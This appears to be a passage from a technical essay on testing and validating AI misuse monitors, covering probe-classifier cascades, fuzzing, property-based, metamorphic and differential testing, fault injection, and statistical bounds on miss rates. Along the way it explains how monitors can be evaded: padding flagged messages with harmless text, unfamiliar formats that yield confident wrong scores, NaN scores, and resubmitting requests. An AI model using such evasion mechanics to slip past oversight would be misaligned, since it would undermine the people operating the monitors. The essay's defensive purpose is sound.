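Suppose a monitor defers 8% of all messages, and the probe costs a ten-thousandth as much as the classifier. The average cost is then 0.0001 + 0.08 = 0.0801 of the classifier's, or about a twelfth. Suppose also that 100 harmful messages arrive (the numbers are invented):

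| Probe's score | Harmful messages | Misses by the classifier if used alone | Misses by the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (flag) | 66 | 5 | 0 |
| Uncertain (defer) | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Low (let through) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 12 | 10 |

The cascade misses fewer messages than the classifier alone, at a twelfth of the cost. The probe catches five messages that the classifier would have missed, but the cascade misses three that the classifier would have caught. If the probe had to classify the 30 uncertain cases alone and missed half of them, it would miss 19 messages in total. A cascade can therefore be more accurate than either part if the two make different mistakes and the probe's scores are uncertain for the messages it tends to get wrong.

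Two practical problems don't show up in the average compute per message. The 8% of messages that reach the classifier take much longer than the rest, which matters if the monitor has a deadline. The share of messages sent to the classifier can also change with the traffic, as the share of hard cases changed between Shewchuk's two grids. If a new kind of document raised it from 8% to 40%, the operator would need five times as much classifier capacity.

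### Results from Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested cascades that combined their selected probe with Gemini models prompted as classifiers. The simplest way to set a cascade's two thresholds is to defer to the Gemini model every input that scores within a fixed distance of the probe's usual threshold. They also used a more flexible method that chooses the two thresholds separately.

The method starts by deferring every message to the classifier and sorts the messages by probe score. It then hands messages back to the probe, starting from the lowest scores, which the probe lets through, and the highest, which it flags. At each step it chooses the end that adds the least error per classifier call saved. The errors at the two ends don't affect each other, so the search is fast. An operator with a fixed budget may get the best result by switching at random between two pairs of thresholds, but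 this is never necessary for the setting with the lowest error.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade, in which a probe defers some messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower error than either method alone. On their weighted measure of error, the probe alone scored 2.64% and Flash alone scored 2.04%. Deferring more messages to the language model increased the error past a certain point. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning text.

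The paper gives several figures for how often the cascade used the language model, and it isn't clear whether they describe the same setting. The caption to its main chart gives a deferred share of 8% for a cascade that beats both of its parts. An appendix describes the same point as having the lowest error, but gives the share as about 3%. According to the introduction, a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of the cost.

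If all messages were equally long, deferring 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and a cost of one fiftieth would mean deferring about 2%. The two figures may come from different settings, or the deferred messages may have been shorter than average. Some test prompts ran to about a million tokens, so costs could vary greatly between messages. Either way, the paper is not good evidence that deferring 8% of messages costs one fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.

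The evidence for better accuracy is weak. Most of the settings have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about their order. The intervals are themselves rough, because the calculation treats the cascade's error as approximately an average of the errors of its parts:

(1 − *d*) · probe error + *d* · classifier error

With 8% deferred, this gives 2.59%. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers in it, so the approximation leaves out the effect that would let a cascade outperform both of its parts. The paper also says in one place that the thresholds came from validation data, and in another that the results came from trying a range of thresholds on the test data. Kramár and colleagues consider this harmless because only one parameter varied. But picking the best point on a curve drawn from test data tends to make the result look slightly better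 than it is.

The saving in compute is much better established, since it follows almost directly from the small number of deferrals. Kramár and colleagues describe similar findings elsewhere. A 2025 study at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues also used the probes they had built to detect high-stakes conversations as the first stage of a cascade.

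### Confident and wrong

Shewchuk's test and a cascade both accept a fast result when a number is far enough from the value at which the answer would change. Shewchuk proved how far the number must be for the answer to be correct, but a cascade's thresholds only reflect how the probe behaved on the data used to set them. On an unfamiliar input, the probe can give an extreme score that is wrong, and the cascade will accept it.

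Suppose the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, and a simple probe's total for a harmful message is 2.2, which the logistic function turns into a score of 0.9. If the same message arrives in an unfamiliar file format that shifts the activations and lowers the total by 5, the score falls to about 0.06, with no indication that the format is new. Because 0.06 is below the lower threshold, the monitor lets the message through without consulting the classifier.

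Suppose the probe confidently lets through 60 of 100 harmful messages in that format, flags 20 and defers 20 to the classifier. If the classifier misses 4 of the deferred messages, the cascade misses 64 in total. Even a perfect classifier would only reduce that to 60, because it never receives the messages the probe let through.

One remedy is to send a random sample of the confident cases to the classifier as well. This takes little extra compute but finds rare mistakes slowly. Suppose the 100 harmful messages in the earlier table arrived among a million harmless ones. The probe confidently let 4 harmful messages through, and the classifier would have caught 3 of them. If the operator rechecks 1% of what the probe lets through, the classifier will catch one of these misses for about every 33 million messages that arrive. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it will also raise about 300 false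 alarms for each miss it catches.

Random checks are more useful for finding large, common failures and for estimating how often the two stages disagree. An operator can improve them by sampling more of the traffic that the training data hardly covered, such as a new language. Random checks should only add scrutiny. Kramár and colleagues warn against randomising the thresholds in a misuse monitor, since someone could resend a request until it passed.

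A novelty detector tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The monitor then defers a message if the probe is uncertain or if the message looks unlike the training data. Some of these checks are simple and exact, such as counting tokens or recognising an unsupported file type. A learned detector can recognise subtler differences, for example by measuring how far a message's activations lie from those in the training data, but it may still miss some unfamiliar inputs, such as a message that uses familiar words for a new purpose.

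Deferring a novel message to a language model helps only if the model classifies it better than the probe does. Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe on short prompts, so a length check would send very long ones to the language model, Flash. Flash missed 6% of the harmful requests in such prompts, twice the probe's rate. Those prompts also take the most computation to defer. A language model is another classifier with its own weaknesses, unlike the slow method in Shewchuk's tests, which is always right.

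The third remedy is to train the two stages on different data, or build them from different models, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. In the Gemini cascade, the probe read the activations of Flash, and Flash was also the best second stage, so a language that Flash handles poorly could weaken both stages. In the invented example, the classifier missed 6 of the 30 deferred messages. If a shared weakness raised that to 18, the cascade would miss 22 in total, three more than the probe would alone.

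Different training data can't help with messages that the probe confidently lets through, because the second stage never receives them. To guard against those misses, a designer also has to send some messages to the second stage for reasons other than the probe's uncertainty.

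## How can software be tested on inputs that nobody listed?

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out two new detection rules, and Windows computers that received them crashed, although the software had passed its tests. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a list that one part of the software filled with 20 entries and another part treated as having 21.

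Each rule is a list of criteria, and a program called the interpreter compares them with details of what is happening on the computer. In February, CrowdStrike had introduced a type of rule with 21 criteria, but the code that gathers the details supplied only 20 values. A simplified version of the comparison shows how the mistake stayed hidden until July:

```python
def matches(criteria, values):
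    for i in range(len(criteria)):
        if criteria[i] != "*" and criteria[i] != values[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

The asterisk is a wildcard that accepts anything. If the last criterion is a wildcard, the program never looks up the 21st value, so it doesn't matter that the value is missing. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The first rules that the company sent to customers also had a wildcard there. One of the July rules had a specific criterion in that field, and the interpreter tried to read past the end of the list. A separate program, the validator, had checked the new rules before release, but it was also written for an interpreter that received 21 values.

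A single test would have exposed the fault if it had run a rule with a specific criterion in field 21 through the real interpreter, using the values that the software supplies in practice. CrowdStrike now runs such a test for every field of every rule type. It also compares the two counts when it builds the software, and the interpreter checks the length of the list before reading from it.

Several methods can generate test inputs without anyone having to think of each one. Each method also needs a test oracle, which is a way to recognise a failure. A weak oracle will miss some wrong verdicts no matter how many inputs the tester tries.

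### Random input

Fuzzing means running a program on random input to see whether it fails. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) report that they tried it after one of them was working from home on a rainy night and noise on the phone line added stray characters to his commands. The characters crashed basic programs that should at worst have printed an error message.

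The team wrote a generator of random characters and ran 88 standard Unix programs on its output, in streams of up to 100,000 characters. They saved the inputs that caused failures and used them to track down the bugs. On each of six versions of Unix, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung (ran without end). Any program that finished normally passed, whatever it had printed. This crude oracle makes fuzzing easy because testers don't need to know the right output.

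*Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found that about 40% of the bugs were still there five years later, although the first team had made the test inputs and the faulty lines of code freely available. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) repeated the testing after thirty years. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's summary of the same title (2021), 9 of 74 programs failed on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on MacOS.

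A program that reads spreadsheets usually rejects random characters early, so a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from valid examples and makes small random changes to them. It records which parts of the program's code each input runs. If a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. AFL, a well-known fuzzer of this kind, records pairs of consecutive code locations, according to the slides *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies*, so a new route through code that has already run also counts as new coverage.

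Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, compared the two kinds of fuzzing on ten Linux programs. They tested the usual human-written version of each program and a new version that AI agents had written from the manual. The old method used 4,280 random inputs, about 12 gigabytes in total, and the newer one used AFL++, a successor to AFL. The two methods together found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written programs and 5 in the AI-written ones. AFL++ found 17 and the old method found 11, with 4 in common. Three of the seven failures AFL++ missed were in a program it couldn't run because the program needs a terminal.

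One failure resembles the Cloudflare outage. In `grep`, a program that searches text for a pattern, each extra `+` in a row doubles the memory needed to prepare the pattern, so 27 of them can take more than 100 gigabytes before the search begins. The AI-written program `ptx` took over ten minutes to index a 2.6-megabyte file with no line breaks. The fuzzer AFL++ reported a hang in `grep` after ten seconds. If a monitor has to answer within one second, its developers need a much shorter limit, or the fuzzer will pass inputs that make the monitor answer too late.

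Structure-aware fuzzers generate input that obeys the rules of a format. The simplified CrowdStrike program shows why this can matter. Suppose a generator makes each of the 21 criteria a wildcard or random text, with equal probability, and the random text never matches the event. The program stops at the first mismatch, so it reads the missing value only if the first 20 criteria are all wildcards and the last is not. That happens in one test in 2,097,152. If the generator instead makes the first 20 criteria match the event, half the tests reach the missing value.

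Valid input can break programs too. In 1995, Miller and colleagues sent 38 graphical programs random sequences of legal keyboard and mouse events, and 10 crashed or hung. In a second set of tests, which in many cases also included garbled messages, 22 crashed or hung.

Generating better test inputs doesn't change the oracle, the check that decides whether an output is correct. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) calls the main limitation of feedback-driven fuzzing "adaptivity without semantic grounding", meaning that the feedback shows which inputs reach new code but not what the output should be. For example, the AI-written version of the file-transfer program `tnftp` silently discards accented letters and other characters outside basic English text typed at its prompt. This causes no crash or hang, so a fuzz test doesn't count it as a failure. A monitor that discarded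 the same characters would lose almost all of a message in Arabic, and fuzzing wouldn't reveal that either.

Fuzzing is most useful for the ordinary code around a classifier, such as the code that opens uploaded files or extracts a verdict from a language model's reply.

### Properties that should always hold

Property-based testing uses a stronger oracle. A developer writes a statement that should be true for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs in search of a counterexample. The function below decides whether a monitor flags a message:

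```python
def should_flag(score, threshold):
    return score > threshold
```

There seems to be nothing here to test. A developer could still write four properties for it, and they fare differently when the score is NaN, the marker for an undefined number:

| Property | If the score is NaN |
|---|---|
| Raising the score never turns a flag into a pass | Doesn't apply, because NaN is neither higher nor lower than any number |
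| Raising the threshold never turns a pass into a flag | Holds, because the function never flags NaN |
| A score equal to the threshold passes | Doesn't apply, because NaN equals nothing |
| Only a score at or below the threshold passes | Fails |

With ordinary numbers, "not above 0.5" and "at or below 0.5" mean the same thing. With NaN, both comparisons are false. The message therefore passes, as it did in the averaging program, although its score is not at or below the threshold. In Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for Python, the last property looks like this:

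```python
@given(st.floats(), st.floats(0, 1))
def test_only_low_scores_pass(score, threshold):
    if not should_flag(score, threshold):
        assert score <= threshold
```

`st.floats()` generates any floating-point number, including NaN, and Hypothesis tries unusual values often enough to find the failure quickly. But a developer who knows that scores should be between 0 and 1 might write `st.floats(0, 1)` for the score too. Hypothesis then leaves out NaN, and the test passes. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) includes instructions for a test-writing agent with a sample test that turns NaN off, which is reasonable for the square-root calculation it checks. The same setting in a monitor's tests would exclude NaN, the score that passes at every threshold.

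A score can realistically be undefined. Its calculation may divide zero by zero, and a language model's activations can themselves become NaN (not a number), as happened in a study that a later section describes.

If the developer changes the function to return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when the score is NaN, the message can still get through. Python treats `None` as false in an `if` statement, so a program with the rule "if should_flag, block the message" won't block it. The test above still fails, as it should. A safer function returns "flag", "pass" or "no verdict", and the calling program has to handle each one. The threshold needs the same check, because a NaN threshold, perhaps from a damaged settings file, would disable the monitor for every message.

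When a property fails, the tool shrinks the input by looking for a simpler one that still fails. Suppose a monitor crashes on a random message of 4,096 characters because of a single stray character. The tool can delete half the message and run the test again. If the test still fails, the tool keeps the shorter message, and if not, it tries the other half. After 12 halvings, only the stray character is left, which is much easier to understand. Some failures need two distant characters together, and for those the tool has to try smaller deletions.

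Thinking of good properties takes time and knowledge of the program. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) automated this work with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. The agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, proposed properties, wrote tests in Hypothesis, and examined each failure before reporting it. It produced 984 bug reports at $5.56 each.

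Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 reports and judged 56% of them valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. They considered 32% both valid and worth sending to the package's developers. One valid report concerned a function in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. The function draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values, but rounding sometimes made it return negative ones. NumPy's developers accepted a correction.

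The 56% estimate is probably slightly too high. The researchers drew their sample from the top 80% of reports, as ranked by the same language model, and their first judgements often differed. But a developer who knows the package could dismiss a bad report quickly, and Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of about $10 per valid bug.

Some of the false reports came from incorrect properties. The agent expected a function called `easter()` always to return a Sunday, but for the older Julian calendar it sometimes returned another day. The developers replied that they had intended this because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ. In another package, the agent assumed that a class named `LookupDict` would behave like Python's ordinary dictionary, but the developers had never meant it to.

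A property can also be too weak. In the study by Shafique and colleagues, agents wrote tests as well as programs, and some of those tests checked only that a program accepted an option, not that the option did anything. For one program, 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed while eleven options had no effect. A monitor with a "strict mode" setting needs a test that finds a message whose verdict changes when strict mode is on.

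### Editing a message and comparing the verdicts

The most useful property to check in a text monitor would be that it flags every harmful message, but no program can check that without a reliable oracle. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two outputs. The tester changes an input according to a fixed rule, runs the software on both versions, and checks whether the outputs are related in the expected way, as *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023), a study of content-moderation software, explains. The expected relationship is called a metamorphic relation.

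One relation for a monitor is that adding harmless text to a flagged message should not make it pass. The averaging monitor from the first section violates this relation. If a message has ten words that each score 0.8, the average is 0.8 and the monitor flags it. Adding ten words that each score 0.1 lowers the average to 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the longer message passes. The tester can detect this fault without knowing whether the original message was harmful. The relation holds in only one direction, because adding text to an acceptable message can make it harmful.

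Testers can derive more relations from format changes. Bold type, extra blank lines or a different encoding of "ü" should rarely affect a verdict. Scores can change slightly, so the tester either compares verdicts or allows a small difference in score.

Every such relation assumes that the edit preserves the meaning, and sometimes it doesn't:

| Edit | Expected result | A case in which the expectation is wrong |
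|---|---|---|
| Add an unrelated paragraph | A flagged message stays flagged | The new text says that the rest is evidence quoted from a court judgment |
| Remove all formatting | The verdict stays the same | "10² mg" becomes "102 mg" |
| Remove spaces at the start of each line | The verdict stays the same | The message is a Python program, in which those spaces determine what runs |
| Put everything in lower case | The verdict stays the same | "Report US to the police" becomes "report us to the police" |
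| Translate into another language | The verdict stays the same | The translator turns a threat into a mild complaint |

If an edit alters a message's meaning, the monitor may be right to change its verdict. Suppose a test of 1,000 edited messages produces 30 changed verdicts. If reviewers find that the edit altered the meaning in 20 of them, only the other 10 are evidence of a fault. The reviewers should also read some of the pairs with unchanged verdicts, since the monitor may have missed a change that mattered. A narrower editing rule is often enough to make the relation hold, such as one that removes bold type but keeps superscripts.

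*MTTM* (2023) reports a large test of this kind on software that detects abuse, pornography and malicious advertising. The researchers derived eleven relations for English and Chinese from 2,000 real messages. They then edited harmful messages in ways that should not have changed the verdict and counted how often the software misjudged the edited version. The highest error rates were 83.9% for Google's moderation service, 82.5% for Huawei's and 51% for Baidu's. The rate reached 91.2% for two academic systems.

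These are maximum figures, so they don't describe a typical edit, and the edits were not a sample of what people usually send. But they show that a system can detect a message and miss a slightly different version of it. Retraining a model on the edited messages reduced its error rates to between 0% and 5.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the original test set. That is good evidence about the eleven kinds of edit the researchers chose, but the model could still fail on other kinds.

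Metamorphic tests also miss consistent mistakes. For example, a monitor that never flags anything satisfies every relation in the table. Starting from messages that people have already labelled harmful, as MTTM does, exposes such a monitor but requires labels again.

### Comparing two programs

In differential testing, a tester runs two programs that should do the same job on the same input and investigates when they disagree. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) applies this method to compilers, which translate programs from a language such as C into processor instructions. The paper's tool, Csmith, writes a random C program. A test harness translates it with several compilers and runs the resulting versions, each of which prints a number computed from the program's final data. If one version's number differs from the others, the compiler that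 produced it is probably at fault.

Most of the work on Csmith went into avoiding false alarms. The C standard leaves the results of 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as adding two numbers whose sum is too large for their type. Two correct compilers may treat a program containing one of these operations differently, so their disagreement isn't evidence of a bug. Csmith has about 40,000 lines of code, and much of its complexity comes from ensuring that every program it generates has only one correct result.

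Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Each compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The developers of GCC, one of the most widely used C compilers, classified 25 of the bugs as release-blocking.

In a more controlled experiment, the team ran a million random programs through 21 versions of GCC and its competitor LLVM, at five optimisation settings each, which took 20 machines about a week and a half. Across these versions, the crash rate fell at least a thousandfold in both compilers, partly because developers were fixing the bugs that Csmith found. By 2019, LLVM could compile a million Csmith programs overnight without crashing or mistranslating any of them. Bugs that remain after years of testing with one generator tend to be those it cannot trigger.

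Adding random programs to the compilers' existing test suites barely increased how much compiler code the tests ran. The existing tests had already run most of the faulty code, but not with the combinations of features that made it fail. A fuzzer that keeps only inputs that reach new code could discard inputs that expose such bugs.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved its central parts correct (a later section explains the proof). Csmith found six silent mistranslations in an unproved part that processes the program first. It also found a mistake in the developers' description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. After the developers made corrections, about six years of processor time of testing found no further wrong translations. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran another two million programs through newer versions and found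 none either. CompCert's lead developer replied that Csmith had still helped greatly during development by exposing missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error.

Differential testing cannot detect a mistake that both programs make. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result, but programs that share a component can easily do so. Both versions of `grep` in the 2026 study hung on repeated plus signs because they used the same pattern-handling library, so comparing them would have shown no difference. Differential testing also misses bugs that the generated inputs cannot trigger. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, so it could not have found a compiler that mishandled NaN.

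For monitors, the clearest use of this kind of testing is to compare a fast version of a program with a slow, simple one. A developer who rewrites an activation probe to process 64 messages at once can keep the old program, run both on a large mix of messages, and look for scores that differ by more than rounding error. A batch containing a short message and a very long one is a good test case, because the program usually pads the short message to the length of the long one, and the padding must not affect the short message's score.

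Comparing an activation probe with a prompted classifier gives weaker evidence, because no standard defines a single correct verdict for every message, and the two will sometimes disagree on borderline cases even when neither has a bug. The messages they disagree on are still worth having people label, particularly when both classifiers are confident.

### Unusual combinations

A monitor might work on very long messages and on messages in Swahili, but fail on very long messages in Swahili. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten properties with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations. Combinatorial testing relies on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few properties at once, and uses a small set of tests in which every pair of values from different properties appears at least once.

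With four properties of three values each, there are 81 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair:

| Length | Language | Format | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | English | Plain text | Typed |
| Short | Swahili | Table | Pasted |
| Short | Arabic | Code | Uploaded |
| Long | English | Table | Uploaded |
| Long | Swahili | Code | Typed |
| Long | Arabic | Plain text | Pasted |
| Very long | English | Code | Pasted |
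| Very long | Swahili | Plain text | Uploaded |
| Very long | Arabic | Table | Typed |

Any two values from different columns appear together in exactly one row. If the monitor fails on every very long message in Swahili, the eighth test will expose it. A failure that needs three particular values, such as a very long table in Swahili, may go undetected, because the nine tests cover only 9 of the 27 combinations of length, language and format.

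The method only chooses inputs. The tester still needs an oracle for each one, and somebody still has to list the properties and their values. If nobody has thought of Amharic, no combination will include it. The CrowdStrike fault depended on a single field rather than a pair, so a list with two values for each field, "wildcard" and "specific", would have led a tester to it.

Choosing options at random is a rougher alternative that needs no planning. In their older style of fuzzing, Shafique and colleagues switched each option on with a probability of one half. Any two options were therefore on together in about a quarter of the tests, and any ten in about one test in a thousand. Thousands of such tests cover pairs many times and also cover some larger combinations.

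### Breaking the parts on purpose

Some unforeseen inputs come from the monitor's own components rather than from users, such as when a disk fills up or a language model returns half a reply. These events may be too rare to occur during ordinary testing, so testers cause them deliberately, a technique called fault injection.

In 1995, Miller, Koski and colleagues tested how programs behave when they are refused memory. A program that needs more memory calls a standard function, which returns zero if there is none left. The team intercepted these calls with their own function, which sometimes returned zero even though memory was available. Of the 53 programs they tested, 25 crashed. In nearly every case they investigated, the program had used the zero as if it were the address of real memory. Several of the programs that crashed were ones an administrator would need if a computer really ran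 out of memory, including those for logging in and for seeing who else was using the computer.

The program `df`, which reports free disk space, checked the result of every memory request it made. It crashed anyway, because it called a library function that requested memory without checking whether the request had succeeded. A developer who reads only the monitor's own code could miss the same kind of fault in a library that the monitor uses to open PDF files.

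As in fuzzing, that experiment checked only whether the program crashed. A monitor needs a stricter check, because letting a message through after a fault may be worse than crashing. If a prompted classifier normally returns `{"flag": true}`, a test could replace that reply with nothing, a truncated `{"flag":`, a version with "true" in quotation marks, or a correct answer that arrives after the deadline. In each case, the test checks that the monitor records "no verdict" and follows the operator's chosen policy. The version with quotation marks should also be tested with "false", because Python treats any non-empty text as true, and a carelessly written program would flag every message.

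Fault injection covers only the faults that the tester injects, and faults can also occur together. A surge in traffic might slow the classifier and fill the error log's disk at once, so a tester who has checked each fault separately should also inject them in pairs.

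## How much can passing tests prove about unseen inputs?

A tester who has tried all of these methods and found no failures still has to decide how much that result proves. A monitor that catches all of 1,000 harmful test messages probably has a low miss rate. But a monitor that misses one harmful message in 1,000 on average would get the same perfect score 37% of the time.

To get a firmer statement, call the true miss rate *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance of catching all *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

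(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if a monitor catches all n harmful messages in a random test sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 harmful messages without a miss, the bound is 0.3%, and a monitor with a higher miss rate would have passed less than one time in twenty. The probability that the miss rate is below 0.3% also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

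To show that its miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a monitor must catch 29,956 harmful messages without a miss. If it misses one, the test needs about 47,400 messages. Even a monitor with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 29,956.

The numbers grow quickly if each slice has to pass separately:

| Claim | Harmful messages needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
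| Miss rate below 1 in 10,000 overall | 29,956 |
| The same in each of 20 languages | 599,120 |
| The same in each of 20 languages, with 95% confidence in all 20 results together | 1,198,240 |
| The same in every combination of 20 languages, 3 lengths and 5 formats | 8,986,800 |

The third row is higher than the second because a bad monitor has 20 chances to pass a test by luck. If its miss rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 in every language, it would have a 64% chance of passing in at least one of them.

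A developer with only 30,000 harmful messages could spread them over the 300 combinations in the last row, with 100 messages each. If a combination produces no failures, the test supports an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate. This is much looser than a bound of 0.01% overall, but I'd usually find it more useful because the test would immediately reveal a complete failure on long Swahili tables. *CUBICS* (2026) takes a similar approach to machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

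### Repeated tests and missing kinds of input

Test writers often break the assumption of independence by making many versions of the same message. Suppose 30,000 test messages come from 300 originals, each reworded 100 times, and the monitor treats all versions of an original alike. The tester then has only 300 independent results, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, accounts for this in its margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole tasks from its set of 76, keeping all the test cases derived from a task together.

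Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results depend on one another, a system that has run without failure can, in some scenarios, deserve less confidence than one that has failed a few times. A plausible reason is that the tests in a long run without failures may only have repeated one another.

The rule of three also assumes that the test messages come from the same mix as the messages the software receives in use. This is hard to arrange for harmful messages. If 100 requests in every million are harmful, collecting 29,956 harmful requests means searching through about 300 million. Developers therefore write many of their test messages or collect them elsewhere.

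Suppose a monitor passes all 29,956 tests but misses 20% of harmful messages in a file format that the test set lacks. If 1% of harmful messages in use arrive in that format, and the monitor catches all the others, its true miss rate is 0.2%, which is 20 times the 0.01% bound. If the format's share rises to 5%, the miss rate rises to 1%, which is 100 times the bound.

More generally, let *s* be the share of harmful inputs in use that belong to kinds the tests didn't cover. If the monitor might miss all of them, the tests support only

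miss rate ≤ 3/*n* + *s*

With *s* at 1% and 29,956 clean tests, the bound is 1.01%. Another million tests of the same kinds would lower it to 1.0003%.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate a share like *s* from the tests themselves, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The tester sorts the test inputs by the behaviour they produce and counts the behaviours that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is

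number of behaviours seen once / number of tests

If 10,000 tests produce 40 behaviours that each occurred once, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

This works because 40 of the 10,000 tests showed a behaviour that no other test showed. Each of those behaviours would have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999 tests, so the next test should also show a new behaviour in about 40 cases out of 10,000.

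*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads images, and counted each route through the code, with or without a crash, as a separate behaviour. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it was below 1 in a million, and AFL had found no crashes. Since a first crash would count as a new behaviour, these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

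AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones, so they aren't independent. Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate in tests on six programs. But the estimates apply only to inputs that AFL can produce from its starting files, and people may send very different ones.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose counting bug reports from test users instead. The resulting estimate is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples of 25 reports. A developer making a single release decision would need to add a margin to the estimate.

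The choice of categories matters even more for monitors. If the only behaviours are "flagged" and "passed", both soon occur many times and the estimate is zero. If each distinct message counts as its own behaviour, the estimate is 100%. A combination of language, length and format is a more sensible category, but the estimate is then the chance of meeting a new combination, which the monitor may handle well. The monitor may also make a new kind of mistake on a familiar combination.

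### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Testing can measure a miss rate of a few per cent fairly easily. Some systems have far stricter requirements, such as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for equipment on airliners. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

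They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Judging by the trend for one program, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Confirming independence at very low failure rates would take an impossible amount of testing.

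Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine evidence with prior belief. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, after a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has a 50% chance of lasting that long again. By the same formula, a monitor that has caught 30,000 harmful messages in a row has a 95% chance of catching all of the next 1,600 or so.

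They also showed that debugging has diminishing returns. For one command-and-control system, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. Common bugs tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each improves the program less.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Many monitors can also be tested quickly, since developers can run stored messages through thousands of copies at once.

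The accuracy of the test oracle then limits what the test can prove. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that cheaper computing has made long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test harness and oracle have become more important. If 0.1% of the labels in a set of 29,956 supposedly harmful messages are wrong, about 30 of the messages are harmless, and a perfect monitor would fail the test by letting them through.

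### Evidence from outside the tests

Several replies to this argument draw on evidence from outside the tests, such as the developers' record with similar products. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion. The estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no good measure of similarity.

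Prior confidence can still make test results more useful, provided it has a sound basis. Salako and Zhao calculate how much prior confidence an assessor needs for operational testing to be worthwhile. If the assessor starts with too little, even good results eventually lower confidence that the system is reliable enough.

Operating history can provide far more evidence than a test laboratory. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for applying evidence from one version to the next when there is little data on the new one. These methods require some reason to believe that the change was an improvement. That can be hard to establish for a monitor retrained on new data, because retraining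 may make it worse on some kinds of message.

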